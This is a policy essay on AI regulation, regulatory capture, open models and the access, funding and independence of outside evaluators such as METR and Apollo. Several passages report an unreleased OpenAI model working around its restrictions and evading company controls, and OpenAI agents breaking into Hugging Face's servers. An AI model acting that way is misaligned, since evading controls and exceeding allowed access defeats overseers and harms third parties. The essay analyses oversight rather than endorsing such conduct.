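Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, made a version of this argument in July 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wrote that the world is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work with the best models only if a few private companies let them. His example was a policy that allowed Anthropic to silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected more to the company's assumption that it had the right to make such a decision than to the policy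 itself. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he sees this as a reason for more researchers to work on it, because outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss.

Events between the two essays weaken part of Howard's case. He thought a newcomer could reach the frontier for about $100 million, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. The United States never introduced the licences that Howard feared, yet the frontier became more concentrated. The cause was evidently mostly the price of computing, so stopping safety legislation would not by itself allow more companies to compete. Licensing could still increase the concentration.

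Gregory Dickinson, the law professor who wrote *Law Proofing the Future*, gives a general reason to expect entrenchment. When a badly designed rule favours a few large firms, each firm gains enough to lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. His reasons for thinking AI especially prone to capture, such as companies knowing more than officials, come from Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper on AI safety and regulatory capture. Dickinson would rely mostly on courts applying the existing law of fraud, contract and injury. But the conditions that favour capture remain when a government declines to regulate, because a company that can outmanoeuvre an agency can also draft its own voluntary code.

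The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the ban because it was good for business. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. On this view, the advocates can be sincere and still do most of the campaigning for a law that mainly benefits the largest companies.

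Open-research critics have more trouble explaining the fight over SB 1047 than public-interest critics do. If rules for the biggest companies protect them from competition, those companies should have wanted the bill. They may have disliked the cost, even though that cost would have hurt a challenger more. Still, the fight supports Ball's view that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out.

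### Compliance costs and small firms

The economic part of the argument depends on fixed costs. A firm has to read the law, write the documents and hire an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose, for example, that a rule costs every AI company $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $20 million. If the smaller company had been making a profit of 8% of revenue, or $1.6 million, the rule would leave it with a loss of $400,000 a year.

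| Invented figures | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the rule | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 10% |
| Small company's profit before the rule | – | $1.6 million |
| Small company's result after the rule | – | loss of $0.4 million |

Vague rules make this worse because firms have to pay lawyers to interpret them. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, smaller European firms will struggle to document what counts as "appropriate" safeguards under proposed EU data rules that would let dominant companies process sensitive data at scale. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The political economy of artificial intelligence* compares AI rules with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and blames the act for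 driving out small banks. The comparison needs care because the number of small American banks had already been falling since the 1980s.

The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would apply only to the makers of the most advanced systems. It estimates that there are five to ten such firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In the invented example, the small company would pay nothing. A firm that spent $500 million on training a model would pay an extra 0.4% on top of that, which would be unlikely to determine whether it entered the market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests further help, including duties that grow with a model's abilities, supervised trial schemes for start-ups, free compliance software and grants for academic developers.

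Exemptions have two weaknesses. They protect firms that are not competing at the frontier, but Howard was worried about the newcomer trying to catch up, which crosses the threshold just as it becomes a serious rival. They can also miss dangerous models, because a threshold based on training cost exempts a cheap model with the same abilities as an expensive one, as Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* points out. On balance, an exemption answers the complaint about cost quite well but does not answer Howard's complaint about permission.

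Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the cost argument will soon be obsolete. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he argues that AI can already read statutes, summarise data and write reports, and that cheap consultancies will sell this work to small firms too. If $1.5 million of the $2 million in the invented example were paperwork, and AI cut that part by 90%, the small company's bill would fall to $650,000. The company would make a profit again, but compliance would still cost it 3.25% of its revenue.

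Ohm does not count the cost of changing the product, and he admits that some duties, such as review by a board and consultation with the public, are hard to automate. Public-interest critics particularly want people outside the companies to take part, so some of their demands would stay expensive even after the cost of paperwork fell.

### Regulating use, and giving models away

Howard proposes regulating the use of AI but not its development. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system would have to meet medical standards, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, sometimes after an audit. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

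This argument was more convincing when models mainly answered questions. The unreleased OpenAI model worked around its restrictions in 2026 while staff were trying it out inside the company. Strictly speaking, they were using it, so Howard's sentence is still true, but a law that applied only once a hospital or bank installed the model would have come too late.

Game theory suggests another problem. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses what happens when one company makes a general model and another adapts it for a particular field. In the 2025 preprint version, the regulator first sets a minimum safety standard for one or both companies. The maker of the general model then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, before the other company adapts the model.

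If a weak standard binds only the specialist, the maker can cut its own safety spending and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Overall safety can then be lower than with no rule at all. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has shown how often real companies behave this way, but they undermine the assumption that regulating use is always the cautious choice.

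Openness also has risks. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Howard responds that most people are not criminals, so wide access gives the model to many more defenders than attackers. This argument is good when defence is quick, as with a software flaw that a programmer can repair overnight, but much weaker for a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes far longer to make.

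There are intermediate arrangements. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring companies to publish a small version of each frontier model, trained on the same data and for the same purposes, after a delay for security. Outsiders could look for faults in the small model, and the company could use their findings to improve the large one. Konwinski's plan for a research commons would give scientists across universities and industry the computing power and models to work at the frontier. His plan would not require releasing every model to everyone, although he also wants to keep the frontier open. Neither plan would help much with faults that appear only in the largest models.

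### Interest and truth

A company that benefits from warning about a risk may still be right about it, though both groups of critics sometimes write as if the benefit made the warning suspect. Smoke alarm makers, for example, profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. When a company has such an interest, it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on its word rather than conclude that the risk isn't real.

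Many of the people who warn of extreme risk would also gain nothing from regulation that helps large companies. In the podcast *The AI Doomers*, Nate Soares and Connor Leahy argue for a worldwide halt to the race towards more powerful AI. Leahy founded an AI safety start-up, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. But a halt would hurt the leading developers more than almost anyone else, so the two are unlikely to be calling for it on those companies' behalf.

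The people involved do not divide neatly into two groups either. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the division between people concerned with ethics and people concerned with controlling advanced AI a caricature, and describes what the two groups share and where they differ.

None of this fully answers R Street, whose theory allows the Baptists to be sincere. But critics must now show that the rule based on a warning protects OpenAI better than it protects the public, not just that the warning is convenient for OpenAI. Whether it does depends on how legislators draft it.

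Critics who favor open research have interests too. Companies that build products on free models save money when governments don't regulate those models. According to Yew and Judge, Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exempt open-source software from the AI Act. The final law did exempt it, except for high-risk and prohibited uses and some that require transparency. Yew and Judge also write that Meta called its Llama models "open-source", a disputed label that could help the company qualify for lighter rules.

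### The argument from democratic legitimacy

Another objection would apply even if developers had perfect knowledge and no wish to profit from it. In October 2026 Altman said that OpenAI took a looser approach to safeguards than Anthropic because it believed the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

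Altman may be right that the risk is worth taking. People accept thousands of road deaths a year so that they can get around. But carmakers do not set speed limits, and being able to predict every crash would not give them a better claim to do so. Similarly, however well Altman knows the risk, he has no authority to accept it on behalf of people who have never bought his product.

Companies make risky decisions every day without a vote, and no society could work otherwise. The argument requires only that somebody answerable to the public set limits on those decisions. Austin asks for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable, and she criticises the US government as much as the companies. President Trump had threatened to use the state's criminal and regulatory powers against developers that tried to slow down, and then invited their chief executives to sign a voluntary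 accord. Austin objects that no legislature chose his policy of speed and no public process tested it, though one might answer that Americans elected him.

The argument doesn't show that the companies' authority should pass to their critics, since nobody elected Kak either. She told the summit that people who represent public interests should drive the conversation, which leaves open how to choose them.

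Austin uses opinion polls to show that officials and executives disagree with the public on AI. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. She also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Critics of safety regulation accept that the public is worried. The R Street Institute quotes a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high.

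These figures are good evidence that most Americans want somebody other than the companies to set limits, but weak evidence of which limits they want. More people supported a pause than immediate regulation, which is odd, because a pause is more drastic and would probably need regulation to enforce it. Some respondents may simply dislike data centres. People can also easily support slower development in general when they aren't given a figure for what it would cost. A poll can show that a policy lacks public support, but it cannot replace a legislature, whose members have to weigh competing aims and then face the voters.

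### More law or less

The two groups disagree about whether to trust the state with more power. Public-interest critics think the companies are powerful because governments have done too little, and they want binding rules. The AI Now Institute's programme, described in Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, includes bans on the worst abuses, testing before and during use, limits on collecting personal data, and strong antitrust enforcement. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, go further and propose an openly anti-capitalist policy, with democratic control over the technology's infrastructure.

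Open-research critics expect that the companies will end up writing the binding rules, or that a hostile government will misuse those rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also warns that a strong regulator could punish developers that had fallen out of political favour. Trump's threats make this danger hard to dismiss. Konwinski would rather spend public and charitable money on a rival to the closed laboratories, though he concedes that it would never match their budgets.

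Each group can also point out that the other's remedy might help the largest firms. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research on how companies use openness to consolidate their power and how the cost of complying with regulation can reinforce concentration.

Kak and Howard would disagree most sharply about a group of universities that had built a very capable model and wanted to publish it. Kak told the summit that nobody should release a system widely without first showing that they had dealt with its risks. If legislators exempted the universities, Meta would ask for the same exemption. Howard would see having to satisfy an official before publishing as the licence he warned about, and OpenAI could wait much longer than the universities for an answer.

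## The case for building expertise outside the companies

An official deciding whether the universities could publish their model would have to judge it without relying on their claims, and would have to judge OpenAI's the same way. The third position starts from this need for independent judgment. Its holders accept that developers know things nobody else does, and conclude that the more a government depends on this knowledge, the more it needs outsiders who can obtain and check it.

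A regulator who receives a company's summary of its safety tests learns something from it. But to check the summary, somebody has to see the raw results or run the tests again, and has to know enough to notice what the company didn't test.

Some people who want expertise built outside the companies fear catastrophe. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that what companies have internally should not get arbitrarily far ahead of what anyone has properly overseen. She expects most people to agree that even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation is too much to accept for getting AI's benefits sooner.

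The Bletchley signatories started from present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but their demand for research independent of industry is close to Barnes's. The two groups disagree mainly about where to look. Barnes wants outsiders to see inside the laboratory, while Kak wants evaluators to go where people use AI. A team based at Anthropic will learn a lot about the company's next model but very little about how a welfare office uses AI.

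Developers have endorsed the idea too. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

### What an independent evaluator needs

An outsider may have access to only the public product, to an unreleased model, or to the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The deepest access includes training records and staff. An outsider who had OpenAI's long-running model and ran tests similar to the company's own would probably have missed the model's faults too. Only someone who could follow how the model was used inside the company was likely to notice them.

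AI companies have already given outsiders access to more than their public products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies.

Even access to a model may not be enough for outside evaluators. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she added that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

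An evaluator also needs the right to publish, especially when the news is bad. METR's work at Anthropic is the best test of this so far. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material.

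A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to hand over the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but trusting METR is not the same as verifying the assessment. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might have suppressed this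 disagreement. It was mild, though, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an alarming one.

An evaluator's funding should not come from the company it examines. METR is funded mostly by donations, and it refuses both funding from frontier developers and gifts from their employees. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from these companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could pay for this if it had to, so the dependence is mild, but it would still lose something in a quarrel with a developer. Anthropic's own rule is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially or operationally.

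A company may also have a say in which outsiders assess it. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will have people working inside OpenAI from December 2026. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, and a government laboratory would screen its visitors too. But a company could also use its power of approval to keep out a known critic, and it would not have to give the real reason.

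Legal protection matters most to people who learn something their employer or host would rather keep quiet. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Independent researchers who use only the public product face a less serious risk, which is that a company can close their accounts if its terms of service forbid their tests.

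### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

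OpenAI announced its agreements a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Transluce, it chose Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares these terms with those at Anthropic and with the legal powers of the European Commission.

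| Evaluator | What it may examine | Who controls publication | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls in them | Ongoing, by Anthropic's promise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, in training, testing and internal use | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence and must confirm what employees tell Apollo | Four months |
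| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Two assessments planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests of their behaviour | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No fixed term announced |
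| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission, which has to protect trade secrets | Permanent power in law |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under an unusual rule, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo about a fault, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

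Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish nothing about it. This is a serious gap because the model that evaded OpenAI's controls was also available only to the company's staff. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to executives, but the foundation controls OpenAI, and no public authority is due to receive them.

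Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and either could decline to renew them. A company can also weaken an assessment by narrowing its scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced work across training, evaluations and internal deployment. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

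EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, if Apollo is right about its limited access, it may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Outsiders cannot tell what the two sides had agreed. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

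Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge even before this dispute, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge but welcomes the investigations as valuable, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

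The European Union can instead compel companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company complies, or when it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict sales of a model.

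A developer can escape these powers only by leaving the European market, but the powers have limits. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have the least power over the unreleased models that an embedded team can see. A regulator also usually has to suspect a problem before it asks about it, while an embedded team may come across one that nobody suspected. The two approaches would work better together than either does alone.

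### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about what staff may tell outsiders. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

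In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

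OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the three had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still send something the rules forbid. Without the documents, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its rules were reasonable or evenly applied. One case is also too little evidence to judge how often companies punish safety staff for candour. A government laboratory would also dismiss people for leaking secrets.

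But the episode shows how much control an employer has over this expertise. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and the researchers lost their access along with their jobs. They still know a lot about last summer's models, but that knowledge will soon be outdated, and confidentiality duties probably limit how much of it they can share. Even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues who saw this happen now have a reason to consult a lawyer before answering METR's questions.

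### Public institutes and their staff

A public institute employs its own staff, so no AI company can dismiss them. In 2023 the British government gave its AI taskforce £100 million and turned it into an institute. By 2025 the organisation, now called the AI Security Institute, reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its access to unreleased models, which Rishi Sunak rightly called privileged, has come from agreements with the companies, and a company can withdraw it.

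The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has also tested models under voluntary agreements, but with far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It has also struggled to keep a leader. The director who replaced the former Anthropic employee lasted about three months.

Replacing a director over a past job at a developer raises a general problem, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a company that makes them. A strict rule against former developer employees would have kept the British institute from hiring its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. It would also have excluded Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR.

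People move between the companies and independent bodies in both directions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their reasoning, lists Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later moved to OpenAI, which dismissed them. The paper also lists Joe Benton at Anthropic, who is now on METR's technical staff.

This movement spreads knowledge that would otherwise stay inside the companies, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Conflicts from a past job are easier to manage, because the employer can make new staff sell their shares and keep them away from work on their old company. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year is a harder case, because they have a reason to be gentle with it this year and don't have to declare that hope. The higher pay at the companies strengthens the temptation. In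 2025 the British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but a fraction of what a frontier developer can offer.

Governments can require a cooling-off period before people move between a company and an evaluator, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include such periods. The wait makes evaluators more independent but can erode their expertise, because an engineer who has spent two years away from a frontier developer may be several generations of models out of date. Training newcomers avoids the conflict of interest but takes years, and they too need access to the newest models to learn the work.

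### Leaks, cost and a small circle

Developers worry that secrets could leak through any outsider with access. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

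METR (2026) says that its precautions include six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. Evaluators who work in the company's offices on the company's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, store fewer of the company's secrets on their own systems. They can still remember what they have read, but so can the company's employees, who greatly outnumber them.

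Cost is a weaker objection. METR (2025) wrote that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, so one line of work would cost at most half a percent as much. Evaluators also take up staff time and computing power, but developers can afford all this. Universities and rights groups often can't, so without public money, cost will tend to determine who becomes an evaluator.

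The complaint that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine is harder to answer. Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Under the stricter standard for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too.

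The evidence so far only partly answers the worry that evaluators will hold back criticism of companies they rely on for access. METR disagreed with Anthropic in print, and Apollo criticised OpenAI while it still depended on OpenAI for access. But these two cases don't show that such frankness is normal, because an evaluator that decided to keep quiet would leave no evidence of it. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot make them leave.

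A law could give embedded evaluators the same security. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Such a law would address Gyges's point about authority, but evaluators and engineers would still have friends in common.

Another difficulty is that there are few evaluators. METR, which the UK AI Security Institute helps fund, examines both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. So a minister who compares the views of METR, the British institute and the Commission may be hearing fewer independent opinions than it seems. If METR's methods overlook a risk, the other two could easily overlook it too.

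Some overlap is useful, since Solaiman also complained that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, but more evaluators with different backgrounds would still help. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. But OpenAI's first assessments all concern its models' behaviour and safeguards. Someone who has spent years handling appeals against automated benefit decisions would broaden the expertise more than a fifth team inside OpenAI.

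## Where knowledge of AI risk is produced

A specialist in benefit appeals and a team inside OpenAI know different things about AI risk. The dispute over who counts as an expert is partly about which of this knowledge governments lack. Researchers have measured who builds the models, where the computers are, who writes the papers and whose papers get cited. The companies are far ahead on some of these measures, but it is doubtful whether they lead on others.

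### Models, computers and papers

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) describes how companies overtook universities in AI research. About 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Universities could not match the companies' data and computing power, and many of their best students left for employers who had both.

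The private sector has kept its lead, producing 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). This isn't a fall from the earlier 96%, which covered large models, because a model can be notable without being large. The panel also reports that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Most governments therefore have little of this computing power within their borders, but the figures combine public and private machines, so they don't show how much companies own.

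Studying the risks of AI models is different from building them, and counts of research papers look quite different from counts of models. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

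Those percentages are probably too low for the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas relied mainly on acknowledgements, and a researcher who writes a paper on a company's time may have no grant to acknowledge. They also left out NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences, because their database did not cover it. They suggest that the dip after 2020 may have occurred because companies had started to publish through their own channels rather than because they were doing less research.

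Papers funded by companies get more attention. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. University researchers aren't necessarily independent of industry. Earlier work cited by Gnewuch and Ruas found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This gives some support to Sarah Myers West's argument that academic advisers can share the industry's view of what matters.

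### What companies and universities study

The most direct evidence comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most of the papers were in OpenAlex, a public research database, but it contained nothing by Anthropic, so the team added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

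They found the papers about safety and reliability in two steps. A keyword search for terms such as "bias", "alignment" and "risk" cut the collection roughly in half. An OpenAI model then judged which of the remaining papers really belonged, which left 1,178. A model also assigned each of these to one of eight topics:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, meaning work to make a model behave as people intend
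- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Papers were classified from their titles and abstracts alone, and each could be given only one topic, so a paper on testing hiring software for racial bias had to go under either testing or bias.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table gives some of the resulting figures for all the generative AI research in the collection.

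| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies but received about two-thirds as many citations. The companies' citation lead was larger in safety and reliability, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. However, universities produced 795 of the 1,178 safety papers. When credit for joint papers is divided, they produced 438 and the companies 255.

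The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. Their interest in ethics and bias faded, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now give that subject much attention. Most of the testing research was about models in the laboratory. When the team asked two AI models to sort the testing papers, the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantially with what happens after release.

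The team also searched titles and abstracts for eight risks and settings that matter once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only 4% of the companies' papers mentioned any of them. Universities wrote 53 papers touching on misinformation and 53 on medicine, compared with 8 and 9 from the companies. The gap was smaller on factual errors, which customers notice and complain about, with 24 papers from the companies and 28 from universities. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although lawsuits over both had begun.

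These results support the critics' claim that company research favours tests before release over studies of effects in use. They are weaker evidence for the motives that Strauss and colleagues blame, which are commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts remote catastrophes ahead of present harms. Universities were not selling chatbots, yet they covered the same eight areas in only 6% of their papers. When AI models sorted the testing papers, the split between laboratory and real-world work was also roughly the same for companies and universities.

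Lack of data could explain much of the universities' neglect. A researcher at Berkeley who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier needs to know how they use it, but the company holds the logs. Strauss and colleagues also make this point, and propose that companies give approved academics samples of the records. Many people who would publish findings on these effects can't study them, which leaves much of the research to companies that have reasons not to publish what they find.

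### What the counts leave out

Citations measure attention, and researchers may cite a paper for reasons that have little to do with what it teaches about risk. Thousands cite OpenAI because they build on its methods. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters. A measure that depends so much on one paper is a poor guide to how much a company's staff know.

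The keyword search is also crude. It counted a paper as medical if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it would miss a study that mentioned only doctors and patients. A paper on using AI to predict share prices could count under finance without discussing risk. The figures of 4% and 6% are therefore best read as rough signs that both shares are small, and the gap between them is too small to support a strong conclusion.

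Companies also know things they don't publish, so counting papers will always underestimate their knowledge. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have held research back for competitive reasons. In 2026, OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the previous model partly on a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks. Outsiders can read the result, but they can't repeat the simulation without the tasks.

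Outside knowledge is missing too, and probably more of it. The collection has nothing from non-profits such as METR, government institutes, newspapers, or any university beyond the six. It also covers only papers that mention language models and similar systems, so a study of a ten-year-old program that scores benefit claims would not appear. Many of the people who know most about the harms named by the Bletchley signatories work on such programs.

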